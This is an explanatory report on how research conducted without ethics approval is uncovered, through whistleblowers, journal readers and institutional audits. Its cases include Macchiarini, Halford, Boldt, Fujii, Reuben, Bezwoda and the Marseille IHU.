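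The 2018 decision also held one of the four whistleblowers responsible for misconduct as a co-author. The university's president, Ole Petter Ottersen, said in Karolinska Institutet's *Seven researchers responsible for scientific misconduct in Macchiarini case* (2018) that the whistleblowers deserved praise, but that reporting could not absolve an author of responsibility. That view of authorship is reasonable, but it may persuade the next co-author with doubts to keep quiet. This matters because co-authors are among the few people who can compare a paper with what happened. One compromise would be to count a report in the author's favour when deciding on blame, much as the university recognised mitigating circumstances for two junior authors of the rat paper.

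### The hotel-room vaccine

William Halford, an associate professor at Southern Illinois University, created a live herpes virus that he hoped would work as a vaccine. In the summer and autumn of 2013, he injected it into at least eight people who had herpes, at two hotels a short drive from his laboratory, according to Kaiser Health News' *Years Before Heading Offshore, Herpes Researcher Experimented On People In U.S.* He had not asked the university's ethics committee for approval, although university policy required him to, Inside Higher Ed reported.

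Two years later he co-founded Rational Vaccines, a company that ran a larger trial in 2016 in a house on the Caribbean island of St Kitts. He could have sought approval from his own university's committee or from one in St Kitts, but did neither, according to *Bypassing an IRB Review, Researchers Held Herpes Vaccine Trial on an Island*. He also offered booster shots inside the United States, where Food and Drug Administration rules prohibited them.

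The participants knew the most about what Halford had done, but they had reasons to stay silent. They had volunteered in the hope of a cure, and speaking out could mean telling strangers that they had herpes. But they had kept their emails, and Kaiser Health News used those of seven participants, along with interviews with one, to reconstruct the hotel injections. For the island trial, its article *Desperate Quest For Herpes Cure Launched Rogue Trial* drew on participants' accounts, a video, emails and other documents. The article also reported that the university had done little to discourage Halford.

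Someone did alert the university. Kaiser Health News' *University Was Tipped Off To Possible Unauthorized Trials Of Herpes Vaccine* reports that the university told the federal government it had learned of possible illegal experiments in the summer of 2017, but said nothing publicly for months. The university's ethics panel opened a full investigation on 5 December, the Associated Press reported, and the medical school halted all its herpes research. Halford had died in June, so no one could discipline him. The following March, three recipients who said the injections had harmed them sued his company, Offord reports in *Recipients of Experimental Herpes Vaccine File Lawsuit*.

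Halford had submitted nothing to the ethics committee, so the evidence of the 2013 injections was in the participants' email. A committee usually hears from participants only if they have its phone number, which is normally printed on the consent form it approved. People in an unreviewed study are therefore the least likely to know whom to call, and Halford's participants ended up talking to reporters.

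### How often do witnesses act?

*How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (Fanelli, 2009) pooled surveys of scientists and estimated that about 14% personally knew of a colleague who had fabricated, falsified or altered data. Five of the surveys also covered what happened afterward.

| People surveyed | Replies | Cases witnessed | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers at one US university (published 1987) | 245 | 78 | Witness tried to verify or remedy it: 46% |
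| Heads of US nursing research programmes (1995) | 88 | 31* | Dean took disciplinary action: 32%; another authority was involved in discipline: 21% |
| Biostatisticians in several countries (1998) | 163 | 49 | Witness stepped in to prevent it: 29%; witness reported it: 22% |
| US professors of health education (2005) | 153 | 33 | Witness confronted the person: 56%; told a supervisor: 36%; told an IRB: 12% |
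| Researchers funded by the US National Institutes of Health (2005) | 2,212 | 115* | Witness reported it: 24%; someone else reported it: 33% |

*Includes plagiarism.

The last row comes from Titus and colleagues (2008), who ran by far the largest of these surveys. They asked only one person per department so that several colleagues would not describe the same incident. Someone reported about 58% of the cases (the row's two figures combined), and the respondents knew of no report for the rest. The health education professors preferred talking privately to making a formal complaint, and the 12% figure for telling an ethics board represents four cases.

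These surveys asked mainly about false data and plagiarism, so the reporting rate for missing approvals could be higher or lower. A missing approval is unambiguous, which should make it easier to report than a suspicious graph. But colleagues rarely see the approval file, and most would assume someone had checked it.

For *On the Willingness to Report and the Consequences of Reporting Research Misconduct* (2020), Horbach, Breit and colleagues surveyed staff at eight European universities in 2017 and analysed written accounts from 194 people who had witnessed or heard of misconduct. Those with permanent jobs had reported it in 59% of cases and those on temporary contracts in 31%. Professors reported more often than lower-ranked staff, while men and women reported at similar rates. Witnesses had reported 11 of 13 cases of fabrication but 16 of 49 disputes over authorship, which fits the idea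 that people report what they can state plainly.

People's reasons for not reporting were mostly about power. "My old boss is too powerful in the community," wrote one researcher on a temporary contract. Others expected managers to do nothing, with some reason, since "no change" was a common answer when Horbach and colleagues asked what had come of a case. Few respondents described harm from reporting, and all who did had permanent jobs. This is only weak evidence that reporting is safe for junior staff, because those with the most to fear may have protected themselves by saying nothing.

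Horbach and colleagues warn against generalising from their percentages. About 20,800 academics worked at the eight universities, and those who wrote accounts were older and more senior than the rest. Still, the pattern makes the Karolinska complaint look unusual, because two of its four signatories, Simonson and Fux, were doctoral students. Signing alongside more senior colleagues may have made it easier for them to complain.

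### Fear of reprisal

In the United States, a hospital or university employee can report unapproved research to the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP). The health department's inspector general reviewed how OHRP dealt with complainants and published the findings in 2017 as *OHRP Should Inform Potential Complainants of How They Can Seek Whistleblower Protections*. OHRP said that complainants often asked it for protection, which it had no statutory power to give, and that some had decided not to report for that reason. The inspector general also read the files of five closed evaluations that had begun with a complaint, and in four of them the complainant had asked for protection or expressed fear of retaliation. Five files are too few to estimate how common this is among complainants, and they leave out everyone who was too frightened to complain.

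Some legal protection existed, but it depended on where the employee complained. Staff of institutions with health department grants or contracts might be protected if they went to the inspector general or the agency funding the research. A nurse who instead reported to the office that specialises in protecting research participants could be worse off, and might not find out until afterwards. The inspector general recommended that the office explain this prominently on its website and ask the health department to consider whether the protections were adequate.

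The inspector general closed the second recommendation as implemented in June 2022. It had called only for a request to the department, so its closure does not mean the office gained the power to protect anyone. Sweden made larger changes. A national board has judged research misconduct cases since 2020, so universities no longer decide whether their own researchers are guilty. Karolinska Institutet's *The Macchiarini case has changed KI* reports that the university now has an anonymous system for reporting incidents and an ombudsman who advises researchers on ethical concerns. Anonymous reporting would have given the four doctors little protection, since few other people could have written their complaint.

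### When the accuser is wrong

Protecting accusers carries a risk for the accused. In one survey in Fanelli's review, 24% of the incidents respondents described did not meet the US government's definition of misconduct. Fanelli suggests that researchers may judge their colleagues more harshly than themselves. This isn't evidence that anyone lied, and some of those incidents may have been serious in other ways. But an institution that treated every report as proven would harm innocent people.

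Even the Karolinska doctors made mistakes. They said the first patient had signed his consent form 17 days after the operation, because the form was dated 26 June 2011. Macchiarini replied that "June" was a typing error for "May". The hospital's computer system showed that staff had scanned the form on 26 May, two weeks before the surgery, and Gerdin accepted his explanation. (Elliott's book, published nine years later, still repeats the doctors' version.) But the form covered only treatment, so the patient had not consented to take part in research. Gerdin also thought most of the doctors' criticisms of the rat experiment described poor science, not misconduct.

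Someone could have used the wrong date as a reason to dismiss the whole complaint. Gerdin checked each allegation separately against the records, which protected Macchiarini from a false charge without discarding the true ones. A fair inquiry would also tell the accused promptly. Heckscher and colleagues found that the university had taken about six months to inform Macchiarini of one complaint, and called the delay unacceptable. The accused should be able to answer the investigator's findings, and the investigator should then be able to answer the defence. Hamsten skipped that second step. If the accusers may have broken a rule themselves, for example by opening medical records, someone else can look into that later, because it has no bearing on whether the patients had a fistula.

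### What turned a report into action

In Stockholm, similar information had very different effects depending on who received it. Hamsten and his predecessor had both made it known that they wanted a permanent professorship for Macchiarini, so accepting the complaint would have meant admitting their own mistake. The head of thoracic surgery had less at stake in his success and could close the operating theatre. The medicines agency and the health inspectorate had legal powers to act without the university's agreement. Reporters had no such powers, but in both cases they could publish what a university had not disclosed.

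The four doctors could also point to dated examinations that contradicted particular sentences in the papers, and Halford's participants had emails. Without these records, both cases might have come down to one person's word against a respected scientist's.

The hospital's 2013 decision was the quickest response and the only one that stopped further transplants in Stockholm, but it stayed largely internal. The hospital did not file a formal incident report, which Asplund thought it should have done after the third patient's operation at the latest. Macchiarini operated on his next patients in Krasnodar.

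## How do journals and their readers catch false claims of ethics approval?

*The Lancet* printed Macchiarini's false claim of ethics approval. Journals usually take an author's word that a committee approved the study. *Raising concerns on questionable ethics approvals* notes that some publishers ask authors to upload the approval itself, but that few journals have adopted the practice. False claims therefore tend to surface after publication, when a reader notices something odd in the paper that may have nothing to do with ethics.

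### Joachim Boldt

Joachim Boldt headed the anaesthesia department at Klinikum Ludwigshafen, a large German hospital. He was a leading advocate of hydroxyethyl starch, a synthetic fluid that doctors used to boost blood volume during surgery. In December 2009 the journal *Anesthesia & Analgesia* published his study comparing starch with albumin, a blood protein, as the fluid that fills a heart-lung machine before an operation.

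Two weeks later a reader emailed the editor, Steven Shafer, to say that the results were strangely consistent for so few patients. *Boldt* (2013), a feature in the *BMJ*, describes what happened next. A second reader wrote the following day, and a senior researcher in the field wrote in January. Shafer expected to find a simple mistake. He noticed only on his third reading that the patients had a perfect acid-base balance after surgery, which he said no one had ever seen. The journal's peer reviewers had missed it too.

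Boldt did not answer Shafer's emails and phone calls. Shafer then had to work out who had the authority to investigate, because the hospital had no ethics committee of its own. In May 2010 the state medical association, whose ethics committee covers all of Rhineland-Palatinate, agreed to investigate.

The association could judge only whether Boldt had followed the profession's ethical code, not whether his results were real. In October it concluded that no committee had approved the study and found no evidence of written consent or of random assignment to the two fluids. The journal retracted the paper. The hospital's inquiry soon found that no patient or laboratory data supported the paper. The head of the team that ran the heart-lung machines said they had not used albumin for this purpose since 1999. Boldt admitted forging his co-authors' signatures on the journal's copyright form, and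 he lost his job.

The readers had suspected the data, but the missing approval was much easier to establish. The association could check for approval mostly by looking in its own files, without Boldt's cooperation, while checking the data meant searching for patient records that might not exist.

### Why some accounts say 88 papers and others 89

The association went on to check 102 of Boldt's articles published since 1999. It found no adequate approval for 89 of them, while 11 had approval and two did not need it, as Retraction Watch's *22 papers by Joachim Boldt retracted, and 67 likely on the way* (2011) reported. Within days it found that one of the 89 had been approved after all, which left 88. (The *BMJ* feature also mentions 68 unapproved articles out of 74, without explaining how those figures relate to the others.)

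Retraction Watch's *Joachim Boldt retraction tally drops by one, editors say* (2011) explains that the association had mistakenly failed to match the article to the approved study because the article had a different title and included fewer patients. The article also said the hospital's ethics committee had approved the study, but the hospital had no such committee. A false statement about approval is therefore good reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the study was unapproved.

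In *The Boldt debacle*, Tramèr (2011) reviewed the 19 articles that Boldt had published in the *European Journal of Anaesthesiology*, which Tramèr edited. Eight claimed ethics approval but had none. Three of these credited an "Institutional Review Board" and five an "Ethics Committee", without details that a reader could check. Before concluding that the approvals did not exist, the association had asked the ethics committees of two nearby universities and the medical association of the neighbouring state. This was sensible because researchers in Rhineland-Palatinate could use other committees until 2001.

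Many German hospitals have no ethics committee of their own, which helped Boldt work without oversight, according to Anesthesia & Analgesia's *Eleven editors in chief issue joint statement on ethical conduct of research*. For the same reason, though, anyone familiar with research at Ludwigshafen could have recognised a reference to the hospital's own committee as wrong. Boldt published about a hundred papers in a decade, each with several authors, but none of these accounts mentions a co-author who raised the alarm.

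Editors of 18 journals agreed to retract the 88 articles without having to wait for proof that the data were false. Miller, editor of the *Canadian Journal of Anesthesia*, explained in one notice that the journal was retracting the paper because Boldt had misrepresented its approval, and that this did not mean the results were fraudulent. The inquiry into the data took until August 2012, eighteen months after the association reported on the approvals. It examined 91 articles and found false data in at least 10, according to Ludwigshafen Hospital's *Hospital Presents Results of Final Report* (2012). For the large majority, the study files were missing or incomplete.

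Retraction Watch's *Now, 240*, published in July 2026, lists 240 retractions for Boldt, more than for any other author. Databases differ in what they include, and RetractBASE's *2025 Annual report* lists 164 retracted articles. Neither total measures false claims of approval, because some of the later retractions are for fabricated data and some are of review articles that relied on Boldt's retracted studies and never needed approval.

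### The warnings about Yoshitaka Fujii

Yoshitaka Fujii of Japan, another anaesthetist, has 172 retractions, which places him behind Boldt in Retraction Watch's ranking. Readers doubted his work long before the retractions. In *Punishing Misconduct*, Kale, Marcus and Oransky (2026) recount that a group led by a researcher named Kranke wrote to *Anesthesia & Analgesia* about its concerns in 2000, and later to a second journal. Fujii defended his work. The group also tried and failed to alert regulators, and it took a decade for the editors of several journals to begin a joint investigation.

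Toho University, where Fujii worked, investigated allegations that he had invented data. It first established that eight of his papers lacked proper ethics approval, and dismissed him. Meanwhile John Carlisle, a British anaesthetist, analysed 168 of Fujii's randomised trials and concluded that real patients would almost certainly not have produced such tidy numbers. At the request of 23 journals, the Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists then examined 212 papers. It found fabricated data in 172, judged 126 of those to be entirely invented, and could confirm only three of the 212 as genuine.

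So checking approvals exposed only a small part of what Fujii had done. A researcher can get a committee's approval for a study and then make up the results. A missing approval can still be an early sign of wider misconduct. Retraction Watch's *Three more retractions for former record-holder Boldt, maybe more to come* (2015) quotes a paper that calls such problems the possible "tip of the iceberg" and urges editors to look for others.

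Kranke's group had suspicions about Fujii similar to those that three readers had about Boldt. The group raised theirs in a published letter, which gave Fujii a chance to reply, and once he had, no one seems to have been responsible for finding out who was right. In Boldt's case, Shafer took on that responsibility and spent months looking for a body that could check Boldt's claims. He found one that also held the relevant records.

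### A campaign group reads a nutrition paper

Readers outside a field sometimes examine papers that specialists have not objected to. In August 2012 the *American Journal of Clinical Nutrition* published a study in which children in Hunan, China, ate Golden Rice, which is genetically modified to provide vitamin A. Greenpeace, which campaigns against genetically modified crops, read and publicised the paper. Chinese authorities investigated and found that the researchers had not properly told the parents that the rice was genetically modified.

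The lead researcher, Guangwen Tang, worked at Tufts University in Massachusetts, whose ethics board had approved the study. Tufts found no evidence that the rice had harmed the children, but concluded that the research had not fully complied with the board's requirements. The journal retracted the paper in 2015, after Tang had tried to block the retraction in court. The journal said the authors could not adequately document that an ethics committee in China had reviewed the study, or that all the parents had received the full consent form.

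Greenpeace objected to the rice itself, and would presumably have objected even if the study had been fully approved. This is a reason to check such a group's allegations carefully, but not to ignore them. The case also differs from Boldt's because the study did have one genuine approval. A study that crosses a border may need a second approval, and a reader who sees the first may not think to ask for it.

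### One approval, 258 papers

The largest investigation of this kind concerns the Institut Hospitalo-Universitaire Méditerranée Infection (IHU-Mi), a research hospital in Marseille. Under its former head, Didier Raoult, the institute became famous in 2020 for promoting the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19. The controversy led critics to read its other papers. In August 2021 the microbiologist Elisabeth Bik publicly questioned some of its ethics approvals, including those for research on homeless people.

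A group led by the independent researcher Fabrice Frank then noticed the same approval numbers recurring in unrelated papers. They searched Google Scholar for one number, 09-022, and found it in 248 studies. Researchers may use one approval for several papers if all of them fall within the approved study, but these papers covered adults and children, sick people and healthy volunteers, and countries from France to Niger. In 2023, the group reported possible problems in 456 studies, including these and other papers by the institute's senior researchers.

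At that stage they had only an outline of the 09-022 approval. They wrote to the 85 journals that had published the studies, and 19 replied. One journal, *New Microbes and New Infections*, had published 135 of the papers, and many members of the institute sat on its editorial board.

Frank, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Follow-up investigation of ethics approvals and regulatory compliance*, extended the search to 2,674 of the institute's publications, of which 1,807 reported research on people. They compared each paper with French law and, where they could, with the approval it cited, and found 871 that seemed not to comply. They reported all 871 to the journals, then dropped 18 after editors had resolved the concerns, leaving 853.

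The group used France's rules on access to public records to obtain the approvals. They asked the institute for the documents and, if a month passed without a reply, appealed to the national commission on access to administrative documents, which said that the approvals should be public. The institute still withheld several. Some documents came instead from the French medicines agency, which had published them after a similar request, and others from the institute's new management or the university hospital. The group obtained 23 of the 68 approvals cited in the 853 papers. Those 23 covered 374 papers because the institute had reused them so often.

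The approval stated which patients and samples the study would involve, and the paper's methods section described what the researchers had done. Comparing the two took patience but little specialist knowledge. The table lists some of the mismatches.

| What the approval covered | Papers citing it | What those papers included |
|---|---|---|
| Growing bacteria from stool samples already in a hospital laboratory | 258 | New samples taken for research, including urine and vaginal swabs, in several countries |
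| A trial of insecticide-treated underwear for homeless people with body lice | 19 | Eighteen unrelated studies, one of them on screening for tuberculosis |
| Detecting rickettsiae, a group of bacteria, in samples sent for diagnosis | 7 | Studies of other infections, including tuberculosis and HIV |
| A study of self-medication in general practice | 5 | Research on COVID-19 patients treated with hydroxychloroquine |
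| A study of existing joint-fluid samples from children | 1 | Throat swabs from healthy children in Israel |

The committee issued the self-medication approval in January 2020, before the institute began studying hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19, so it could hardly have been considering the later treatment study. Of the 258 papers that cited approval 09-022, Frank and colleagues judged that at least 235 fell outside it and 15 might fall within it. The other eight gave too little detail to judge. The institute's researchers submitted two of the 258 papers after the French press had reported on the problem.

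At least 304 of the 374 papers (81%) described procedures outside the approval they cited. One passage of the article gives 283 instead, which would be 76%. These percentages do not apply to all of the institute's work, because the group concentrated on the approvals that appeared most often. Of the full 853 papers, 343 mentioned no ethics approval, 194 described research abroad without mentioning approval there, and 75 seemed to describe research approved only after it had begun. A paper could fall into more than one of these categories.

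### What the inspectors found, and how the institute replied

Most of the approvals came from the institute's own ethics committee. But French law requires an independent regional committee to approve a study before it starts if doctors will take samples or give treatments beyond a patient's normal care. Of the 853 papers, 85 explicitly described studies that followed patients forward in time, which generally fall under this rule. Only eight of those 85 cited a regional approval.

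According to Frank and colleagues, government inspectors from the General Inspectorate of Social Affairs found that the six members of the institute's committee were either close to the institute or had a direct interest in its research. The committee's form did not include the study protocol or the patients' condition, so members could not easily tell what they were approving. If a reader had asked the committee to confirm an approval, it might well have done so truthfully, but the reader would have learned little about whether anyone had properly reviewed the study.

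In one case, the approval document itself seems to have changed. The committee had approved a study of rectal and vaginal swabs from the institute's medical students on condition that a regional committee also approved it. Inspectors from the medicines agency reported that the institute supplied a version without this condition, which looked like a final approval. The agency stopped the study and also objected that researchers had obtained consent from students who were their subordinates.

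The institute's defenders have disputed many of the findings. A representative of Aix-Marseille University, which worked closely with the institute, told editors at the publisher PLOS that one paper had wrongly described its study as prospective. The representative said the researchers had only analysed existing material and did not need written consent. This explanation could have justified the approval, but it meant the paper was inaccurate, and the editors found that it did not fit the reported data. For another paper, the representative argued that collecting lice from people's bodies was not research on people. PLOS retracted both papers.

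Two of the institute's authors replied in a since-withdrawn preprint (a paper posted without peer review). They relied on a university ethics committee's review of 269 of the articles, which had found possible problems in only two. Frank and colleagues took this as evidence against the committee. The two authors in turn accused their critics of conflicts of interest.

Frank and colleagues are plainly not neutral. They did not register their analysis in advance and could not have a second person check every paper, though when two assessors disagreed, they kept the milder judgement. The better reason to believe their general finding is that other bodies reached similar conclusions. A report that the university itself commissioned on eight papers found that seven broke French law and the eighth cited the wrong ethics decision. Journals have retracted all eight. A national evaluation body also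 found systematic failures to follow the law while Raoult was head.

Not all 853 papers were necessarily attempts to evade review. Frank and colleagues accept that a few of the problems came from honest mistakes. A junior researcher whose institute had its own ethics committee might reasonably have assumed that the committee's approval was enough. The altered document and the use of a lice trial's approval for a tuberculosis study are much harder to explain as honest mistakes.

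By April 2026, journals had retracted 64 of the institute's papers and issued 270 expressions of concern, which warn readers that a paper is in doubt without retracting it. The publisher Elsevier issued 170 of these warnings and had still not finished an investigation it announced in 2023. Well over half of the 853 papers had neither a retraction nor an expression of concern.

### Asking for more than a sentence

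After its experience with Boldt, *Anesthesia & Analgesia* began requiring authors to name the committee that had approved their study. Every author also had to sign a statement that they had seen the original data. The signatures should make honest co-authors more careful, but Boldt had forged his co-authors' signatures on another form. A journal would therefore need to contact each author separately to confirm that the signatures were real.

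The *European Journal of Anaesthesiology* went further in July 2010, before the full extent of Boldt's false claims was known. It required authors to state the committee's name and address, its chair's name, the protocol number and the date of approval. Most authors whose manuscripts lacked these details supplied them within days. But by the following spring, Tramèr wrote, a dozen manuscripts that the journal had sent back for this reason had not been resubmitted. Some of those authors may have had no approval to report, while others may have preferred a less demanding journal.

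Zoccatelli, Tramèr and Elia (2018), in *Identification of ethics committees based on authors' disclosures*, tested whether anyone could verify an approval from the details disclosed in an article. They took the 74 articles from 2011 that needed approval and claimed to have it, searched online for each committee, and wrote to those they found.

| | All five details given (34 articles) | Four or fewer (40 articles) | Total (74 articles) |
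|---|---|---|---|
| Committee identified | 25 | 19 | 44 |
| Committee replied | 18 | 18 | 36 |
| Committee confirmed approval | 15 | 9 | 24 |

Claims with fuller details were confirmed more often, although authors with a sound approval are probably also more willing to describe it. Two-thirds of the claims remained unconfirmed, but they were not necessarily false. Some committees had trouble searching their archives for studies several years old, and two in Austria cited data protection. When Zoccatelli and colleagues wrote to a committee in Poland, the article's first author replied, sending an approval for a larger study and saying that it covered this one too. An editor who treated a committee's silence as proof of evasion would accuse many innocent researchers.

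Ignaz Wessler, who managed the state ethics committee in the Boldt case, told the *BMJ* that editors should hold a copy of the approval before publishing any study. He said Boldt's conduct would not have happened if all journals had done this. A copy would have exposed many of the Marseille mismatches if an editor had compared it with the paper. It would also stop an author who would write a false statement but not forge a document. But Wessler's claim is probably too hopeful, because some authors do forge approvals. He Jiankui, who had to register his trial because of a journal's rule, posted a forged approval with the entry, and only the hospital could show that it was false.

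Frank's group proposed an easier measure in 2023. Publishers could store each paper's approval number as searchable data, together with the country and the type of participants. A computer could then list every number that appears on an implausible variety of studies, without an editor having to suspect anyone first. Number 09-022 would have turned up in such a search years earlier. The search would not catch an approval number invented for a single paper, so editors would still need ethics committees to reply to their inquiries. The group thinks editors are more likely than outsiders to get a reply because they have a stronger claim to the documents.

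### After the false claim is known

A paper can remain in the literature after its claim of ethics approval is proved false. In *Fate of Articles That Warranted Retraction Due to Ethical Concerns*, Elia, Wager and Tramèr (2014) checked Boldt's 88 articles in January 2013, almost two years after the editors promised to retract them. Journals had published retraction notices for 79. Only five of the retractions met all the study's criteria, including a freely available notice that gave the reason and a clear mark on an article that readers could still see. Two publishers said legal threats from Boldt's co-authors had stopped them from retracting six of the articles.

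Journals' record on retractions improved with time. McHugh and Yentis (2019), in *An analysis of retractions of papers authored by Scott Reuben, Joachim Boldt*, examined papers by Boldt, Fujii and Reuben, an American anaesthetist who fabricated clinical trials. Journals had retracted 94% of those that warranted it. But the list of papers warranting retraction kept growing. In 2018 the University of Giessen, where Boldt had worked earlier, recommended retracting every article for which he was the responsible author. The *European Journal of Anaesthesiology* retracted one of them, from 1987, in February 2026. The most recent retraction that Retraction Watch describes happened because another reader wrote to the publisher.

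Other doctors relied on Boldt's work in the meantime. British medical societies withdrew their guidelines on intravenous fluids in 2011 because of it. When researchers pooled trials of hydroxyethyl starch for a 2013 analysis in *JAMA* and left out seven of Boldt's, starch was associated with a significantly higher risk of death and kidney injury, which the full set of trials had obscured. The results of a separate review that looked only at deaths hardly changed without his studies, so the damage depended on the clinical question.

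Readers can catch a false claim of ethics approval only after a study is published, which is too late to protect the people in it. The Ludwigshafen inquiry concluded that Boldt's research had harmed no patients, based on the 455 it could identify. Two patients had adverse events and recovered, but the inquiry could not rule out the study drug as the cause in one case. The hospital had no record of formal consent for many participants, and because most of the study files were missing or incomplete, there may have been others whom no one could trace.

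## What do audits and inspections catch?

Readers usually see a study only after it ends, but the institution that hosted it can look sooner and has the list of approvals. Many hospitals and universities run routine audits, which check records without prior suspicion, and some regulators send inspectors. What these checks find depends heavily on where the auditor starts.

### Two abstracts without an approval

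Scott Reuben, the American anaesthetist who fabricated clinical trials, headed the acute pain service at Baystate Medical Center in Massachusetts. Shortly before the hospital's annual spring research week in 2008, its chief academic officer, Hal Jenson, ran a routine audit of summaries of the studies staff were due to present. He noticed that two of Reuben's seemed to have no ethics approval, according to Anesthesiology News' *Routine Audit Uncovered Reuben Fraud* (2009).

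The missing information could have had an innocent explanation, because when several hospitals run a trial together, often only those that enrol patients have an approval on file. Jenson asked a colleague to speak to Reuben about it, and the hospital began an inquiry that lasted until January 2009. WBUR's *Mass. Doctor Allegedly Faked Studies* (2009) reported that the inquiry concluded Reuben had made up some or all of the data in 21 papers over 13 years. In many cases he had invented the patients too. The check had therefore led to the discovery of fabrication, which is not strictly evasion of review, because an experiment that never took place doesn't need approval.

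The audit worked because Jenson compared research output with the list of approved studies. Reuben wrote the abstracts, presumably to get credit for the studies, but the ethics committee kept the list. Jenson could make the comparison without suspecting Reuben or knowing anything about painkillers.

People who did know the subject had less success in detecting the fraud. The journals' peer reviewers raised no concerns, although one colleague later told Anesthesiology News that Reuben had not had a single negative result in 15 years. Steven Dunn, an anaesthetist in the same practice, doubted Reuben's approach to pain relief until Reuben showed him a convincing study, which turned out to be fraudulent. Dunn said it would be hard to challenge a colleague who says he has data on seven patients, because nobody can be sure that he didn't treat them.

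Evan Ekman, an orthopaedic surgeon, also became suspicious. He had agreed to review one of Reuben's manuscripts, but when he asked which surgeon had worked on the study, Reuben stopped replying. Ekman later found himself listed as a co-author on the published version and said that Reuben had forged his signature. The hospital's inquiry was already under way by then, according to Scientific American's *A Medical Madoff*, so the audit was the trigger.

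The audit was still about twelve years late. Jenson told Scientific American that Baystate published about 200 studies a year and might have audited only 5% of them, or roughly ten. Full audits are slow because someone has to find and read the patients' records. Checking whether a study has an approval is much faster, and a hospital of that size could probably do it for all 200.

Reuben lost his medical licence and was later convicted of healthcare fraud. Kale and colleagues report that he received six months in federal prison and had to repay more than $360,000 to drug companies.

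### "We have not checked backwards"

Visitors from abroad were the first to make this comparison at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. Werner Bezwoda, who chaired haematology and oncology there, reported at the American Society of Clinical Oncology's meeting in May 1999 that women with high-risk breast cancer did better on very high doses of chemotherapy, followed by a transplant of blood-forming stem cells, than on standard treatment. Three other trials presented at the same session found no significant benefit.

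Doubts about Bezwoda's results and ordinary caution before a large investment both seem to have prompted the audit of his trial. Colleagues became suspicious because his results were so different from the others, according to PBS News Hour's *Falsified Bone Marrow Study* (2000). The Cancer Letter's *South African Investigator Bezwoda Admits Falsifying Data In High-Dose Chemo Study* (2000) reports that US Oncology, a Houston company, was considering helping to run a larger trial of his treatment and arranged and paid for an audit first. Joseph Bailes, a company executive who was also the society's president, said that prudence called for an audit whatever the findings, but he also noted that Bezwoda's trial was the only positive one of the four.

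The auditors visited in January 2000. Bezwoda had reported on 154 patients, but the auditors received records for only 58, all of whom seemed to have had the high-dose treatment. Weiss, Rifkin and colleagues add in *High-dose chemotherapy for high-risk primary breast cancer* (2000) that the auditors saw no signed consent forms and that the ethics committee had no record of approving the treatment. Bezwoda then admitted that he had misreported which drugs the comparison group received. The university dismissed him after a six-week inquiry, according to *South African University Finds Research Misconduct* (2000), a notice in a US government newsletter.

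A second audit examined an earlier trial, published in 1995, which had helped persuade American insurers to pay for the treatment. *An on-site audit of the South African trial of high-dose chemotherapy* (Weiss, Gill and Hudis, 2001) describes a search through more than 15,000 sets of medical records for the trial's 90 patients. The auditors found records for 61 patients, of whom only 25 appeared to have received the treatment Bezwoda had assigned. He had reported no deaths from the treatment, but the auditors found at least three in the high-dose group that it might have caused.

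They also compared Bezwoda's other published trials with 15 years of the ethics committee's minutes and found nine that he had reported as approved but the committee had never approved. Jenson would do the same kind of check eight years later, on a smaller scale.

The committee's chair, Peter Cleaton-Jones, told Oncology News International (*Bezwoda 1985 Breast Cancer Transplant Study Fraudulent*) that the university had a strict policy before a study began, but "we have not checked backwards". He called the logistics overwhelming, which is true of hunting for 90 patients among 15,000 records, but reading old minutes is a much smaller job. He also told Magardie (2000, *Disgraced Bezwoda misled his patients*) that the university might start requiring an ethics certificate with every abstract submitted to an international conference. That rule would have had a good chance of stopping Bezwoda's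 1999 presentation if someone had confirmed the certificate with the committee.

Bezwoda worked for both the university and the provincial health authority. Cleaton-Jones said that the university had no record of Bezwoda's trials or their funding, and that Bezwoda might have treated the women as part of normal care at the state hospital. Reuben was employed by a private practice, and Baystate could find no record of Pfizer's research payments, although Pfizer insisted that it had paid the hospital properly. An auditor who had searched either institution's accounts for unapproved research might have found nothing.

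### Auditing every study on a cycle

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans, audits its research on a regular schedule, whether or not anyone has raised doubts. Compliance officers at its 107 research sites check every consent form each year and audit every study on people once every three years. These officers report to the head of the institution and work independently of the research department, according to Tsan, Nguyen and Brooks (2015), in *Using Quality Indicators to Assess and Improve Human Research Protection Programs*.

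*Protecting human subjects participating in research* (Tsan and Puglisi, 2023) presents twelve years of results. The table shows how many studies went ahead without the required ethics approval.

| Year | Study audits | Conducted without required ethics approval |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2,102 | 1 (0.05%) |
| 2011 | 3,558 | 2 (0.06%) |
| 2012 | 4,249 | 1 (0.02%) |
| 2013–2021 | 33,392 | 0 |
| Total | 43,301 | 4 (0.01%) |

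That is about one case in 11,000 audits. Long studies were audited more than once, so there were fewer studies than audits. The figure covers only studies that researchers completed without approval, not those that started before approval. Tsan and colleagues counted eight such early starts between 2010 and 2012. They also found 17 studies completed without approval from a second committee, which the VA requires in addition to the ethics committee's approval.

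Between 2010 and 2021, auditors found 31 studies that had continued after their approval lapsed, in about 31,500 audits of studies that needed continuing review (there are no figures for 2015). Even with these included, the rates are far below what researchers admit to in surveys, although the surveys covered different people and asked different questions.

Hospitals collected these figures on themselves, so some may have under-reported. Tsan and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because the officers were independent and visits from the VA's central oversight office had confirmed some of the improvements. From 2012 to 2021, the audits also found about 1,050 missing or unsigned consent forms out of roughly 809,000.

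A hospital in Seoul used a quicker method and found much worse compliance. Park, Nam and colleagues (2018), in *‘Screening audit’ as a quality assurance tool in good clinical practice*, asked investigators to send in their study files, then checked whether any documents were missing and whether the consent forms were in order. Of 462 approved studies, they graded 11.9% as critical, meaning that several documents were missing or there was a problem with consent. Another 39% had major problems. These grades are rough, since auditors agreed only moderately when grading the same files.

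The lower-risk studies in Seoul tended to get worse grades, so a hospital that audits only its riskiest studies may miss the most careless researchers. Many investigators sent nothing, and the reply rate fell from 73% in the first year to 26% in the second. The hospital later ran full audits on some of the studies with no reply or a critical grade and found serious violations. Ignoring an auditor's request is weak evidence of misconduct by itself, because busy people often ignore requests, but it is a sensible reason to look at that study next.

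### Could these audits find work that nobody submitted?

These audits mostly could not catch unapproved studies that were missing from the auditors' lists. The Seoul auditors drew their sample from approved studies, and the VA's officers work from a list of active ones. The four unapproved VA studies presumably got onto that list some way other than through approval, for example because the second committee knew about them.

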